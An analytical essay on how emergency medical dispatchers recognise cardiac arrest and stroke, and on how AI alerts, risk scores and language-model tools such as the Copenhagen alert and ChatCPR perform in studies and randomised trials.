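Kahneman and Klein class medicine as a fairly regular environment, but they had in mind people who can see their patients. A dispatcher has only words and sounds. *Medical dispatchers' perception of visual information in real out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports interviews with ten Copenhagen dispatchers about cardiac arrests they had handled that security cameras had also recorded. The dispatchers had often pictured the scene differently from what the recording showed.

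The physical signs of cardiac arrest are consistent, since the patient is always unresponsive and never breathes normally. Most of the variation comes from callers. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that dispatchers took longer to recognise an arrest when the caller offered a diagnosis instead of describing what they saw, especially if the diagnosis was wrong. Dispatchers were better at recognising an arrest when the caller said that the patient was dead, but those patients were less likely to survive and bystanders more often refused to do CPR, so the cue is reliable but not very useful.

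Experience can mislead dispatchers about seizures. Only about 2 percent of calls that describe a seizure turn out to be cardiac arrests. A dispatcher who learns on the job that jerking means epilepsy will almost always be right that the patient is not in cardiac arrest, but will miss a group of arrest patients who have better than average odds of survival.

Researchers have also looked for words that signal cardiac arrest. *Spontaneous trigger words associated with confirmed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* examined 80 calls from the area around Tampere, Finland, of which 51 were real arrests. Callers used a median of three trigger words whether or not the patient was in cardiac arrest. This suggests that counting trigger words won't distinguish real arrests from calls that only sound like them. The words may still be useful in other calls, because the false alarms in this sample had all sounded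 like arrests to a dispatcher.

Dispatchers recognise some stroke symptoms more easily than others. Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues interviewed 15 dispatchers (13 nurses and two paramedics) at the Oslo centre in 2022 for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024). The dispatchers found a drooping face, a weak arm or disturbed speech easy to identify, and many also relied on symptoms having started suddenly. They struggled with dizziness, confusion and a patient who "is not himself", particularly in old people with several illnesses, where an infection can look the same. In an earlier study at the same centre, 87 percent of the strokes that dispatchers caught had the classic signs.

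### Practice and feedback

Cardiac arrests are rare for any one dispatcher, though how rare depends on the centre. In Copenhagen they made up 918 of 108,607 emergency calls in 2014, or 0.8 percent. The Western Australian ambulance centre studied in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* handled 2,698 confirmed arrests in 2020 with about 90 call-takers, so each would have taken roughly 30 that year, or one every 12 days. Alachua County in Florida had 129 arrest calls between January and mid-November 2018, with about eight dispatchers on duty at a time. Covering a whole week takes four or five times that many people, so each would have handled three or four arrests over the period.

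More experience with cardiac arrests seems to help dispatchers. *Protocol* (Meischke, Painter and colleagues, 2016), a published plan for a training trial, cites a Finnish study in which 22 percent of patients survived if their dispatcher had handled fewer than four arrests during the study, and 39 percent if the dispatcher had handled more than nine. That study covered only 373 witnessed arrests over six years, so even the experienced group may have seen just a couple of such cases a year. It was observational, and the busier dispatchers may have differed in other ways, but a gap of 17 points is large enough to take seriously.

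Clinical experience only partly substitutes for experience as a dispatcher. Among the 11 Copenhagen dispatchers interviewed for *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*, the nurses had a median of 25 years in nursing but only 54 months in dispatch, and the paramedics had 30 years as paramedics but only 36 months in dispatch. Decades of seeing patients in person teach someone what a stroke looks like, but not how a frightened son will describe one over the phone. Kahneman and Klein had this sort of boundary on expertise in mind.

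Feedback is the weakest of the conditions for building expert intuition in emergency dispatch. The Oslo dispatchers told Jamtli and colleagues that they very rarely found out what had been wrong with a patient, and their centre had no system for telling them. It used to review some of each dispatcher's calls once a year, but stopped because it was too busy and had too many new staff to train. In Western Australia, most of the call-takers looked up their cardiac arrest cases afterwards, but the system showed them little more than whether the crew had taken the patient to hospital or recorded a death.

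The feedback dispatchers do get is lopsided. They usually hear nothing more after sending an ambulance to a healthy person. They usually hear nothing after failing to send one to a stroke patient either, unless the family complains, and the Oslo dispatchers said that complaints influenced how they worked. One recalled a supervisor's remark that nobody gets credit for not sending an ambulance. These signals would teach a dispatcher to send more ambulances, but not to tell strokes from infections any better. Jamtli and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found no clear improvement in dispatchers' recognition of stroke over recent decades, which is roughly what one would expect if dispatchers seldom learn the patient's diagnosis.

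Centres can fix some of this with training. In the trial that Meischke and colleagues planned, dispatchers took mock calls from actors playing bystanders, and an instructor who had listened in then told them what they had missed. They had four sessions of three calls over six to eight months. In real arrest calls checked later, dispatchers who had completed at least three sessions recognised the need for CPR in 68 percent of the more challenging calls, compared with 53 percent for everyone else, including the untrained control group. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one, because people who finish a course may be keener than those who drop out.

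Handling the caller is one dispatching skill that meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Dispatchers practice it on every call and get immediate feedback, because they can hear whether a screaming caller has calmed down or a compliant one is really doing compressions. A dispatcher with ten years of calls probably has excellent intuition about callers but much less consistent intuition about diagnoses.

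### How dispatchers combine the script with a hunch

Dispatch nurses in Oslo use a criteria list that is meant to support their judgement and leave room for it. Many of those Jamtli and colleagues interviewed followed it to the letter anyway, sending an ambulance whenever a patient met a criterion, even when their professional opinion was that the patient didn't need one. They attributed this to their training and fear of complaints, and one called the list a "lifeline". Jamtli and colleagues note that these nurses used a flexible tool much as dispatchers without medical training use a rigid one, and that this probably sends out ambulances unnecessarily.

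The dispatch centre has to answer 90 percent of emergency calls within 10 seconds, so dispatchers cut calls short when others were waiting. Most thought a patient's history and medication highly relevant to a suspected stroke, but when rushed they asked only about symptoms. They could rarely consult a colleague or the doctor on call. In the earlier Oslo study, dispatchers spent a median of 55 seconds assessing the strokes they missed.

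These were 15 volunteers from one busy centre, with a median of two years in the job, and newer staff may stick to a list more closely than veterans do. Other work suggests that practice varies in Norway. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* cites reports that nurses at Norwegian centres differ in how closely they follow the protocol, and *Do emergency medical dispatchers choose the same response to serious injury* starts from the view that decisions about injuries involve a lot of individual assessment despite the decision tool.

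In Western Australia the script is much stricter and the call-takers have no clinical training, yet they described using intuition all the time to work out what callers' answers meant. One said that callers don't say "he's not breathing" but that he is asleep and not responding, and that she picked up more from what she heard as she took more arrest calls. Several treated any doubtful answer about breathing as a "no", preferring to start CPR and stop if they were wrong. Others broke the long CPR instructions into smaller steps because callers sometimes missed parts of them. Many of the nurses felt they had much less room for judgement than these call-takers found, even though the nurses' list was more flexible.

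### Should experts be free to depart from the script?

The argument that they should has four premises:

1. Experienced dispatchers notice things in a call that the script does not ask about.
2. When their judgement conflicts with the script, their judgement is usually better.
3. They can tell their sound hunches from their unsound ones.
4. The good departures help patients more than the bad ones, and the loss of consistency, harm them.

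The interviews make it plausible that dispatchers notice extra things. Kahneman and Klein similarly describe nurses in newborn intensive care units who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but couldn't say how. When researchers questioned the nurses about specific cases, they found that the nurses had relied on real cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

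It is much harder to show that dispatchers are right when they disagree with the script. The London study of overrides was too small to settle the question. For cardiac arrest, the evidence leans towards the script, at least for its opening questions. Danish dispatchers improved when they were trained to use their list on every call, and *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* concluded that stricter adherence might also improve recognition in England. A dispatcher who skips the question about breathing because the answer seems obvious loses the most valuable cue in the call.

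The claim that dispatchers know which hunches to trust is the weakest of the four. Kahneman and Klein found that people in general are bad at judging this, and a dispatcher who never learns how calls turned out can't improve.

Whether dispatchers' departures from protocol help on balance depends on their direction. Wrongly upgrading a call sends a crew on a wasted journey, which matters when ambulances are scarce, but if a call is wrongly downgraded, a patient may die at home. Upgrading on a hunch is therefore easier to defend than downgrading on one, even if the hunch is only moderately accurate.

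The argument holds best for how a dispatcher talks to the caller, including rewording a question the caller has misunderstood. It also holds for interpreting ambiguous answers about breathing, where experience helps and a false alarm does little harm. It is reasonable when no category in the script fits, although the dispatcher then has to reason the problem out, as the commander did with the woman on the sign, and can't count on recognition. Kahneman and Klein consider sensing that a case is abnormal to be itself a mark of expertise. The argument fails for skipping the first questions in a possible cardiac arrest, and it has little support for vague neurological symptoms, where the cues are weak and dispatchers rarely learn how the case ended.

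The Oslo nurses who send ambulances they think nobody needs may well be right, since about five in six suspected strokes there turn out to be something else. The centre could check this by having dispatchers record their estimate of the chance of stroke before they send the ambulance as usual, then comparing it with the hospital's diagnosis. This would take a few seconds per call, put no patient at risk, and give the dispatchers the feedback they lack.

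Kahneman and Klein would also expect a statistical model to outperform a person when cues are weak, because it can pick up faint patterns and apply them consistently. But they add that a model needs many similar cases and a reliable record of how each one ended. A centre that never links its calls to hospital diagnoses can't supply that record to a developer or to its own dispatchers.

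## What AI advice is, and why most alerts about rare emergencies are false

Copenhagen's dispatch centre does have such a record, because Denmark keeps a national registry of cardiac arrests and the centre can match its calls to the registry by the patient's personal number. This is partly why the best-documented AI alert in emergency dispatch comes from Copenhagen. Alerts are only one kind of output an AI system can show a dispatcher.

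### What the dispatcher sees, and when

Take the wife whose husband is "sort of snoring" on the kitchen floor. Her dispatcher might get any of these, in invented wording:

| Form of advice | What appears on the screen | When it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | "Possible cardiac arrest" | When the model's score passes a cut-off |
| Risk score | "Cardiac arrest: 34%" | From early in the call, changing as it goes on |
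| Ranking | This call, listed above four others | When calls are waiting for an ambulance |
| Next question | "Ask how long the gaps between breaths are" | While the dispatcher is still gathering facts |
| Summary | "Male, collapsed, not responding, snoring" | During the call, or when passing it to a colleague |
| Recommendation | "Send highest priority and start CPR instructions" | Once the model has enough to go on |

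An alert is a risk score with a cut-off applied. It is quick to read, but a call that barely passes the cut-off produces the same alert as one that scores 99 percent. Showing the score keeps that difference, though the dispatcher then has to decide what to do about a score of 34 percent while talking to a frightened caller. The score also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 34 in every 100 calls with that score are cardiac arrests. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data, and none of the 11 checked its calibration.

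A ranking compares patients with each other, so it can't show that the lowest-ranked patient is safe to leave. On a night with many severe emergencies, that patient may be dying too. A suggested question is probably the safest form of advice, because a poor one wastes only a few seconds and the dispatcher still makes the judgment. The worst errors in summaries are omissions, which are hard to notice. If the summary in the table left out "snoring", a colleague who took over the call would lose the best clue in it.

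The value of any of these depends on when it arrives. "Possible cardiac arrest" may change what the dispatcher asks next if it appears 40 seconds into the call, but it is a distraction at 100 seconds, when the patient's wife is already doing compressions. A model that has to give advice at 20 seconds, however, may have little more than an address.

Some advice comes after the call is over. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a training system in which an AI model plays the caller in any of 57 types of incident, and software checks whether the trainee followed the agency's protocol. Staff compare the software's assessments with the recording before using them for coaching. This gives trainees quick feedback, which working dispatchers mostly lack.

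### How the Copenhagen model works

The Copenhagen model dates from 2018, and its design is fairly simple:

1. A neural network turns the sound of the call into text.
2. A second model, the classifier, reads all the text so far and estimates the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. It repeats this every second, so each estimate rests on slightly more of the conversation.
3. The software compares the probability with a threshold that the developers fixed in advance.
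4. If the probability is above the threshold, a conspicuous warning appears on the dispatcher's main screen. It doesn't block other work, and the dispatcher can ignore it.

In the kitchen call, the estimate might stay near zero while the wife gives her address, rise when she says "he won't answer me", and cross the threshold during the talk about snoring. The dispatcher sees only the warning, which comes without reasons. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the model as its example of a medical tool that doesn't explain its predictions. So the dispatcher can't tell whether the word "snoring" or a transcription error triggered the warning.

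The developers first tested the model on recordings of the 108,607 emergency calls that Copenhagen handled in 2014 (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*). The model's sensitivity was 84.1 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the dispatchers who had taken the calls, and its specificity was 97.3 percent, compared with 98.8 percent for the dispatchers. It flagged arrests after a median of 44 seconds, ten seconds sooner than the dispatchers recognised them.

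The centre then ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a sensitivity of 85.0 percent and a specificity of 97.4 percent, almost exactly as before, although models often do worse on data their developers did not choose. Alerts came a little over 80 seconds into the call on average, including about 15 seconds for the police, who answer Denmark's emergency number first, to hand the caller over. Dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert.

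The live accuracy figures cover only the calls that the model processed. Because of downtime, it didn't process a quarter of the 226,130 calls the centre received. The outages affected arrest calls and other calls in equal proportion, so the model flagged only about 64 percent of all the arrests phoned in. Dispatchers, who had no such outages, recognised 77.5 percent.

### Why most of its alerts are false

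The model processed 169,049 live calls, and 1,110 of them were cardiac arrests, or about one call in 152. Of these, 85.0 percent is about 944, which leaves 166 that the model missed. The other 167,939 calls were something else, and a specificity of 97.4 percent means that the model wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of them. That is about 4,370 false alerts. Adding the two gives roughly 5,310 alerts, of which 944, or 17.8 percent, were true. The same sum for the dispatchers uses a sensitivity of 77.5 percent and a specificity of 99.6 percent:

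| Out of 169,049 live calls | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests flagged | 944 | 860 |
| Arrests missed | 166 | 250 |
| Other calls wrongly flagged | 4,370 | 670 |
| Share of flags that were true | 18% | 56% |

A model can be right about 97 percent of ordinary calls and still be wrong in four alerts out of five, because there are so many ordinary calls. A 2.6 percent error rate on 168,000 ordinary calls produces far more alerts than an 85 percent detection rate on 1,110 calls that involve the rare emergency.

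The calculation is easier to reuse with odds. Before anyone knows anything about a call, the odds that it is a cardiac arrest are 1 to 151. An alert multiplies those odds by sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 85.0 / 2.6, or about 33. The odds after an alert are 33 to 151, which is the same 18 percent. A dispatcher's own suspicion multiplies the original odds by 77.5 / 0.4, or about 194, which makes them 194 to 151, better than even.

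The starting odds depend on how common arrests are among the calls, even when the model and its multiplier stay the same. If one call in ten were an arrest, the same model would be right in 78 percent of its alerts. At Copenhagen's real rate, specificity would have to rise from 97.4 to 99.4 percent, with no loss of sensitivity, for half of the alerts to be true. That would mean removing almost four in five of the false alerts.

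If the centre had displayed every alert, its dispatchers together would have seen about two true alerts and nine false ones a day. An individual dispatcher might see a false one every few shifts. That is a light load compared with what many hospital staff face, but a dispatcher who keeps a mental tally will still notice that most of the alerts are false.

False alerts also vary in how much harm they do. Blomberg and colleagues found that dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac arrest response, an ambulance plus a car with a doctor, to nearly two-thirds of the falsely flagged calls in the trial. Presumably many of those patients were seriously ill with something else. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, 1,519 more calls would have received that response over the 16 months, raising the number of lights-and-sirens dispatches by 2.7 percent. Dispatchers would also have recognised 54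 arrests that they missed, or one for every 28 extra dispatches. Many ambulance services would probably accept that ratio if they had the crews. The calculation assumes that dispatchers obey every alert, though, and in the randomised comparison the alerts made no significant difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised.

### What happens when the threshold moves

A developer can reduce the 4,370 false alerts by raising the threshold, but the model will then miss more arrests. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Developers often set the threshold by deciding what false alarm rate they will tolerate. *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, a retrospective study of emergency calls, was designed to report a cardiac arrest model's performance at several such rates.

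The next table roughly shows the tradeoff in Copenhagen. Only the row marked "actual" comes from measurements. The others assume that the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for arrests and one for all other calls, a standard simplification that won't be exactly right.

| Threshold | Specificity | Arrests flagged | Arrests missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
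|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.6% | 700 | 410 | 670 | 51% |
| Actual | 97.4% | 944 | 166 | 4,370 | 18% |
| Loose | 95% | 1,010 | 100 | 8,400 | 11% |
| Very loose | 90% | 1,060 | 50 | 16,800 | 6% |

Each step toward finding more arrests adds more false alerts per extra arrest. Moving from the strict setting to the actual one adds about 15 for every extra arrest found, the next step about 60, and the last about 170. The right setting depends on how many wasted journeys are acceptable to avoid missing one arrest, which is a question for whoever runs the ambulance service because better software engineering can't answer it.

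In the strict row, where the model's specificity matches the dispatchers', the model would have flagged about 700 arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 860. If the estimate is roughly right, dispatchers were better than the model at telling arrests from other calls, and the model found more arrests mainly because it had a lower threshold for raising an alert. The comparison slightly favours the dispatchers because they saw about half of the alerts. Even so, the 54 missed arrests show that the model can add something, because it doesn't miss the same patients as the dispatchers.

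A lower threshold also tends to produce earlier alerts, because the probability usually rises as the caller talks. A centre could therefore accept more false alerts to get the true ones sooner, and for cardiac arrest that might be the better reason to lower the threshold.

### Stroke: adding the patient's medical records

The model that Iversen and colleagues trained on Bergen calls uses both the call recording and the patient's medical history. One part transcribes the recording with a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, that the project had adapted to emergency calls, and then classifies the transcript. A separate part uses hospital records and prescriptions, which can include an earlier stroke, blood thinners or diabetes drugs. The system combines the two outputs into one probability and flags a stroke above 0.5. Norwegian dispatchers already collect the patient's national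 identity number, so a live version could in principle fetch the records during the call.

This could help with the dizzy or confused older patients whom dispatchers find hardest to judge, because their records may show a stroke risk that doesn't come up in the call, such as an irregular heartbeat treated with blood thinners.

The researchers trained the model on two-thirds of 2,980 recorded calls and tested it on the rest, rotating the calls until it had been tested on every one. Sensitivity was 81.0 percent and specificity 79.6 percent. A little over half of its stroke flags on those calls would have been correct. But 684 of the calls, or 23 percent, were for strokes, because the researchers had deliberately collected stroke calls and added a random sample of others.

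Bergen takes about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, and the study's patient numbers suggest that about 1 percent are strokes. At that rate the model would produce about 450 true alerts a year and 11,300 false ones, so only one alert in 26 would be true. Oslo's dispatchers do better, since about one in six of the strokes they suspect is real. Iversen and colleagues didn't tune the threshold and call the work exploratory, so a different threshold may work better. It would also help to run the model only on calls in which the dispatcher already has some reason to suspect a stroke, because strokes are much more common among those calls.

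Another weakness of the data is that about half of the stroke calls came from 2019, but all the calls without a stroke came from 2022. The centre handled calls in the same way in both years, but callers may have talked about different things after the pandemic, so a model can learn to detect the year of a call instead of signs of a stroke.

In a small test on calls that dispatchers had got wrong, the model caught missed strokes better than it corrected false alarms. It flagged 9 of 14 strokes that dispatchers hadn't suspected, but cleared only 9 of 41 patients they had wrongly suspected of stroke.

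### What newer models have shown, mostly on recordings

The Copenhagen figures are old, but they still seem to be the most complete accuracy figures from live use of an AI alert in dispatch. Results for newer systems generally come from tests on past calls. The 11 model-development studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed skipped calibration, and none tested its model on data from somewhere else. Only two of the 18 studies in the review were randomised trials.

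The South Korean model DyLM-OHCA is one of the more promising newer models for detecting cardiac arrest. According to OwnYourAI, a commercial site that summarises AI research for businesses, the developers trained the model on 158,973 call transcripts and it works within the first 60 seconds of a call. Its AUROC is 0.937. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen arrest higher than a randomly chosen other call, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

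But AUROC takes no account of how rare arrests are. A measure that does is AUPRC, which is roughly the average share of alerts that are true as the threshold drops from finding no arrests to finding all of them. This model's AUPRC is 0.456. The same model can look excellent on AUROC and middling on AUPRC, and AUPRC is closer to what a dispatcher would experience. Neither figure comes from live calls. Asia Business Daily's *From 119 Call to Hospital Transport* reported in May 2026 that South Korea's disease control agency and National Fire Agency are bringing AI into cardiac arrest care from the emergency call onwards. That work may produce live results before long.

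*Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (2026) shows the effect of starting odds in the opposite case. The study used the short notes that dispatchers in Nanning, China, type during calls about chest pain, breathlessness, fainting and similar symptoms. The researchers trained a model on records from 2021 to 2024, mostly using whether each of 300 common pairs of Chinese characters appeared in the notes, and tested it on 10,191 records from 2025. Its AUROC was 0.808, well below the Korean model's. Age, sex, call time and other structured details alone gave 0.681, so the notes improved the predictions considerably.

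When the researchers ranked the 2025 patients by predicted risk, 791 of the 1,019 people in the top tenth (78 percent) died at the scene, stayed dangerously unstable or got rapidly worse. This weaker model was right that often because nearly a quarter of all the 2025 patients had such an outcome. Two-thirds of the patients with these outcomes were still ranked below the top tenth.

The share of critical patients had also fallen, from 35 percent in the training years to 24 percent in 2025. A model trained on the older rate will tend to overstate everyone's risk until someone recalibrates it. This kind of drift affects a ranking of patients by risk less than it affects a fixed alert threshold.

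### Tools that ask questions and give instructions

The models described so far produce a number. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, produce text, so they can also suggest a question, write a summary or talk to the caller.

*InTriage* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual prototype that combines most of the forms in the first table. It transcribes the call, extracts key facts, prompts for missing ones and suggests a triage decision. On about 40 hours of real telephone recordings, it got roughly one word in seven wrong. It scored 73 percent for extracting key information on F1, a measure that falls both when the software misses facts and when it records wrong ones. These figures measure how well it takes notes, not whether its triage suggestions are right. A misheard word could also lead it to suggest a question that misdirects the dispatcher.

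*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went further and had language models play both the caller and the dispatcher. After each turn, software sorts the conversation into one of 32 complaints, or into "lack of information", and gives the dispatcher model the matching instructions. This is a reasonable way to keep a language model close to a protocol. Four doctors rated 100 simulated calls and found that the dispatcher model contacted the right other services in 94 percent and gave advice in 91 percent. But the simulated callers were language models too, tuned with samples from only five real 911 transcripts, and they probably give clearer answers than panicked real callers. Li and colleagues propose the system for training and for testing protocols, which seems the right use for now.

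Other developers want the software to speak to whoever is with the patient. *Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)* (2025) presents a voice agent that guides a stroke assessment before the patient reaches hospital. One reason given for using it is that dispatchers in some studies recognized as few as 41 percent of strokes.

ChatCPR, an open-source language-model agent from 2026, coaches a caller through CPR without needing a dispatcher. Earlier voice assistants did poorly in a small 2023 test, *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*. Nearly half of their answers had nothing to do with CPR, and only 28 percent suggested calling the emergency services.

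Nimit Desai and colleagues published the ChatCPR study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, and UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes its design. The researchers first scored six general models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on simulated emergencies. The checklist had basic items, such as where to press and how fast, and advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The models averaged 90 percent on the basic items and 70 percent on the advanced ones. The researchers then built ChatCPR from dispatcher training material and revised it until it stopped making the mistakes they had seen. After these revisions, it scored 100 percent on both sets of items.

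To compare ChatCPR with human dispatchers, the researchers took 12 publicly available recordings of 911 calls in which a dispatcher had given CPR instructions. They scored the dispatcher's words and ChatCPR's without knowing which was which. Dispatchers met 85 percent of the basic items and ChatCPR met all of them. On the advanced items, dispatchers met 63 percent and ChatCPR met 99 percent. John Ayers, one of the developers, explains in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that ChatCPR missed only one item, because it asked about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order.

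These gaps are large but believable, because software is good at reciting every step, which people do badly under stress. Twelve calls is a small sample, though, and public recordings may not be typical. The recorded callers were responding to the dispatcher, and nobody gave chest compressions on ChatCPR's instructions. The developers also built ChatCPR to follow the same guidelines that the checklist came from.

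The checklist doesn't measure time either. By Ayers's own figures, American dispatchers take about 75 seconds to recognise an arrest, and compressions start nearly three minutes into the call. More than half of the delay comes after recognition, while the dispatcher is getting the patient onto the floor and explaining what to do. ChatCPR could lengthen that stretch if it covers every advanced item before the first compression, or shorten it if it gets the caller pushing first and corrects the technique afterwards. Timing callers with a practice dummy would show which it does, without putting patients at risk.

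## Does the advice improve decisions? The dispatch trials

Tests on recordings, like those of ChatCPR and the Korean model, can measure how accurate AI advice is, but nobody acts on the advice. To find out whether it improves decisions, researchers have to randomly assign some dispatchers to see it and others not to, then compare what the two groups do. The two randomised trials in the review by Lee and colleagues did this. One tested the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert, and the other tested a ranking of less urgent patients in Sweden.

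### What has to be true for advice to help

AI advice should improve dispatch if all of these hold:

1. The model makes fewer mistakes than the dispatcher, or makes them on different calls.
2. The advice arrives before the dispatcher has decided.
3. The dispatcher follows the advice more readily when it is right than when it is wrong.
4. The better decision changes what somebody does for the patient.

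Accuracy studies mostly address the first premise, and often only the first half of it.

The gain in correct decisions depends on how often the model and the dispatcher would disagree, and on what the dispatcher does then:

gain = (A × F) − (B × G)

A is the share of decisions that the model gets right and the dispatcher alone would get wrong, and F is how often the dispatcher switches to the model's answer in those cases. B is the share that the dispatcher alone would get right and the model gets wrong, and G is how often the dispatcher switches to the model's answer in those cases.

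Suppose a dispatcher working alone gets 70 of 100 decisions right. The model would correct 15 of the dispatcher's 30 mistakes but get 10 of the other 70 decisions wrong, so it would score 75, as would a dispatcher who always followed it. A dispatcher who accepts two-thirds of the good corrections and a fifth of the bad ones scores 78, better than either alone. One who accepts half of both kinds scores 72.5.

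### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues ran their trial during the model's 16 months of live use. Whenever the model's estimate crossed the threshold, the software randomly either showed the alert or recorded it silently. Dispatchers who accepted an alert were instructed to send the full cardiac arrest response at once.

The software randomised 5,242 calls, showing the alert in 2,581 and hiding it in 2,661. The researchers then checked the patients against the national cardiac arrest registry and dropped 4,588 calls, which left 654 arrests for analysis. Of the dropped calls, 4,283 were false alerts. The researchers excluded the other 305 for reasons such as a repeat call about the same patient, a call from the police, or CPR that had begun before anyone phoned.

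| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

The published article swaps some of these counts between the groups in places, but the counts given here match the group sizes. None of the differences is statistically significant. For recognition, P was .15, and the counts are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

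The trial had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it around a 10-point gain, because the model had recognised about 10 percentage points more of the arrests in earlier recordings than dispatchers had. But that gap was measured across all arrests, including those the model missed, whereas the trial analysed only arrests the model had flagged. These were also easier for people to recognise. Without seeing the alert, dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of them, compared with 77.5 percent of all the arrests the model processed. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points, less than the planned gain.

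If dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition would have risen from 90.5 to 100 percent, and the trial would have found a significant difference. But with 654 arrests, the alerts had to prevent nearly six in ten misses for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. At the miss rate of the group without alerts, dispatchers who saw alerts would have missed about 30 arrests. They missed 22, so the alerts prevented perhaps a quarter of the misses, if they prevented any. Confirming a gain that small would take about 1,700 arrests in each group, or seven years of Copenhagen's calls at the trial's pace.

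In the formula, A was 9.5 percent and F was about a quarter, which gives the observed gain of 2.6 points. B × G is missing because the researchers had removed the false alerts. They had randomised those calls too, so they could have checked whether dispatchers who saw a false alert sent more doctors' cars than those who didn't, but the article gives only a combined figure for both groups.

The same dispatchers also handled both the calls with visible alerts and the calls with hidden ones. If they learned from the alerts to notice arrests sooner, they would have improved on the calls with hidden alerts too, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as "some concerns", the middle of three grades. The researchers registered the trial only in August 2019, eleven months after it began, though late registration is more worrying when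 a trial reports a success.

In a 2024 review of ways to improve recognition of cardiac arrest, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found no other randomised trial of any kind. A centre deciding whether to buy such an alert can reasonably conclude that displaying it, with little training, does not produce a large gain, though the trial can't rule out a gain of several points.

### Whether the model catches what dispatchers miss

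Dispatchers missed roughly 250 arrests, and the analysed Copenhagen calls include 54 of them, 22 with the alert shown and 32 with it hidden. By design, the model had flagged all 54. If dispatchers had seen and followed those alerts, recognition across all the arrests that the model processed would have risen from 77.5 to about 82 percent. The model also missed many of the other arrests that dispatchers missed, and the researchers left out the calls for the rest.

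The model and the dispatchers make many of the same errors, and the reasons for the model's misses suggest why. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the caller had described a completely different condition in 31 percent of the arrests that the model missed. In 28 percent the caller said the patient was breathing normally, and in 23 percent there was a language barrier. All three also mislead people. A model that works from the words of the call can't recover a fact that the caller never mentioned or got wrong. But it can detect a combination of words that a busy dispatcher overlooked, and the 54 arrests suggest that this happens fairly often.

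Other comparisons of models and dispatchers give mixed results. In a study by Chin and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues reviewed, a model was right in 75.0 percent of cases and the dispatchers in 76.8 percent. In another, by Wang and colleagues, the model was right in 60.8 percent of cases and the call-centre specialists in 47.6 percent. The model overrated the urgency of fewer patients (31.1 against 45.7 percent) but underrated it for slightly more (8.1 against 6.7 percent), which is the more dangerous mistake. We can't work out A and B from overall figures like these, because they don't show whether the model and the people were wrong about the same patients.

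### Twenty seconds

In Sweden, a cardiac arrest model's clearest advantage over dispatchers was speed. Byrsell (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Race against time*, compared the two on recordings of 851 arrest calls. The model recognised 86 percent of the arrests and the dispatchers 84 percent, but within the first minute the model recognised 36 percent and the dispatchers 25 percent. When both recognised an arrest, the model was 28 seconds faster on average.

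The Copenhagen alerts also came before most decisions, as the second premise requires, but they barely sped those decisions up. Dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after the software recorded one without showing it to them. They seem mostly to have kept questioning the caller until they were satisfied themselves.

Blomberg and colleagues estimated that acting on every alert immediately would have brought recognition forward by 20 seconds. Under the King County formula, starting CPR 20 seconds earlier raises the chance of survival by about 0.8 percentage points, or one more survivor in 130 patients. The benefit would be smaller for a typical patient in the trial, because only about a fifth had the shockable rhythm that the formula assumes. Acting on alerts immediately would require little, though, and the benefit would be worthwhile if alerts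 could come a full minute earlier.

### From recognition to treatment

The fourth premise is that a better decision leads to better care. In Copenhagen, dispatchers who saw the alerts missed 22 arrests, but they recognised about 90 others without starting CPR instructions. Instructions would have been useless in some of those calls because the caller couldn't reach the patient, and may have been unnecessary in others, since health workers made more than a quarter of the calls. But CPR could probably have helped some of the 90 patients, and an alert that reads "possible cardiac arrest" doesn't help when the dispatcher has already recognised the arrest. It also can't shorten the roughly 50 seconds that passed, on average, between recognition and the first instruction.

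Byrsell's thesis has a useful comparison. Swedish dispatchers received training and a new support system called STEP, in place of an older criteria list. Across 958 arrest calls, these changes followed:

| | Criteria list | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised, among arrests possible to recognise | 85% | 92% |
| Callers gave compressions on the dispatcher's instructions | 61% | 75% |
| Median time to first compression | 240 seconds | 200 seconds |
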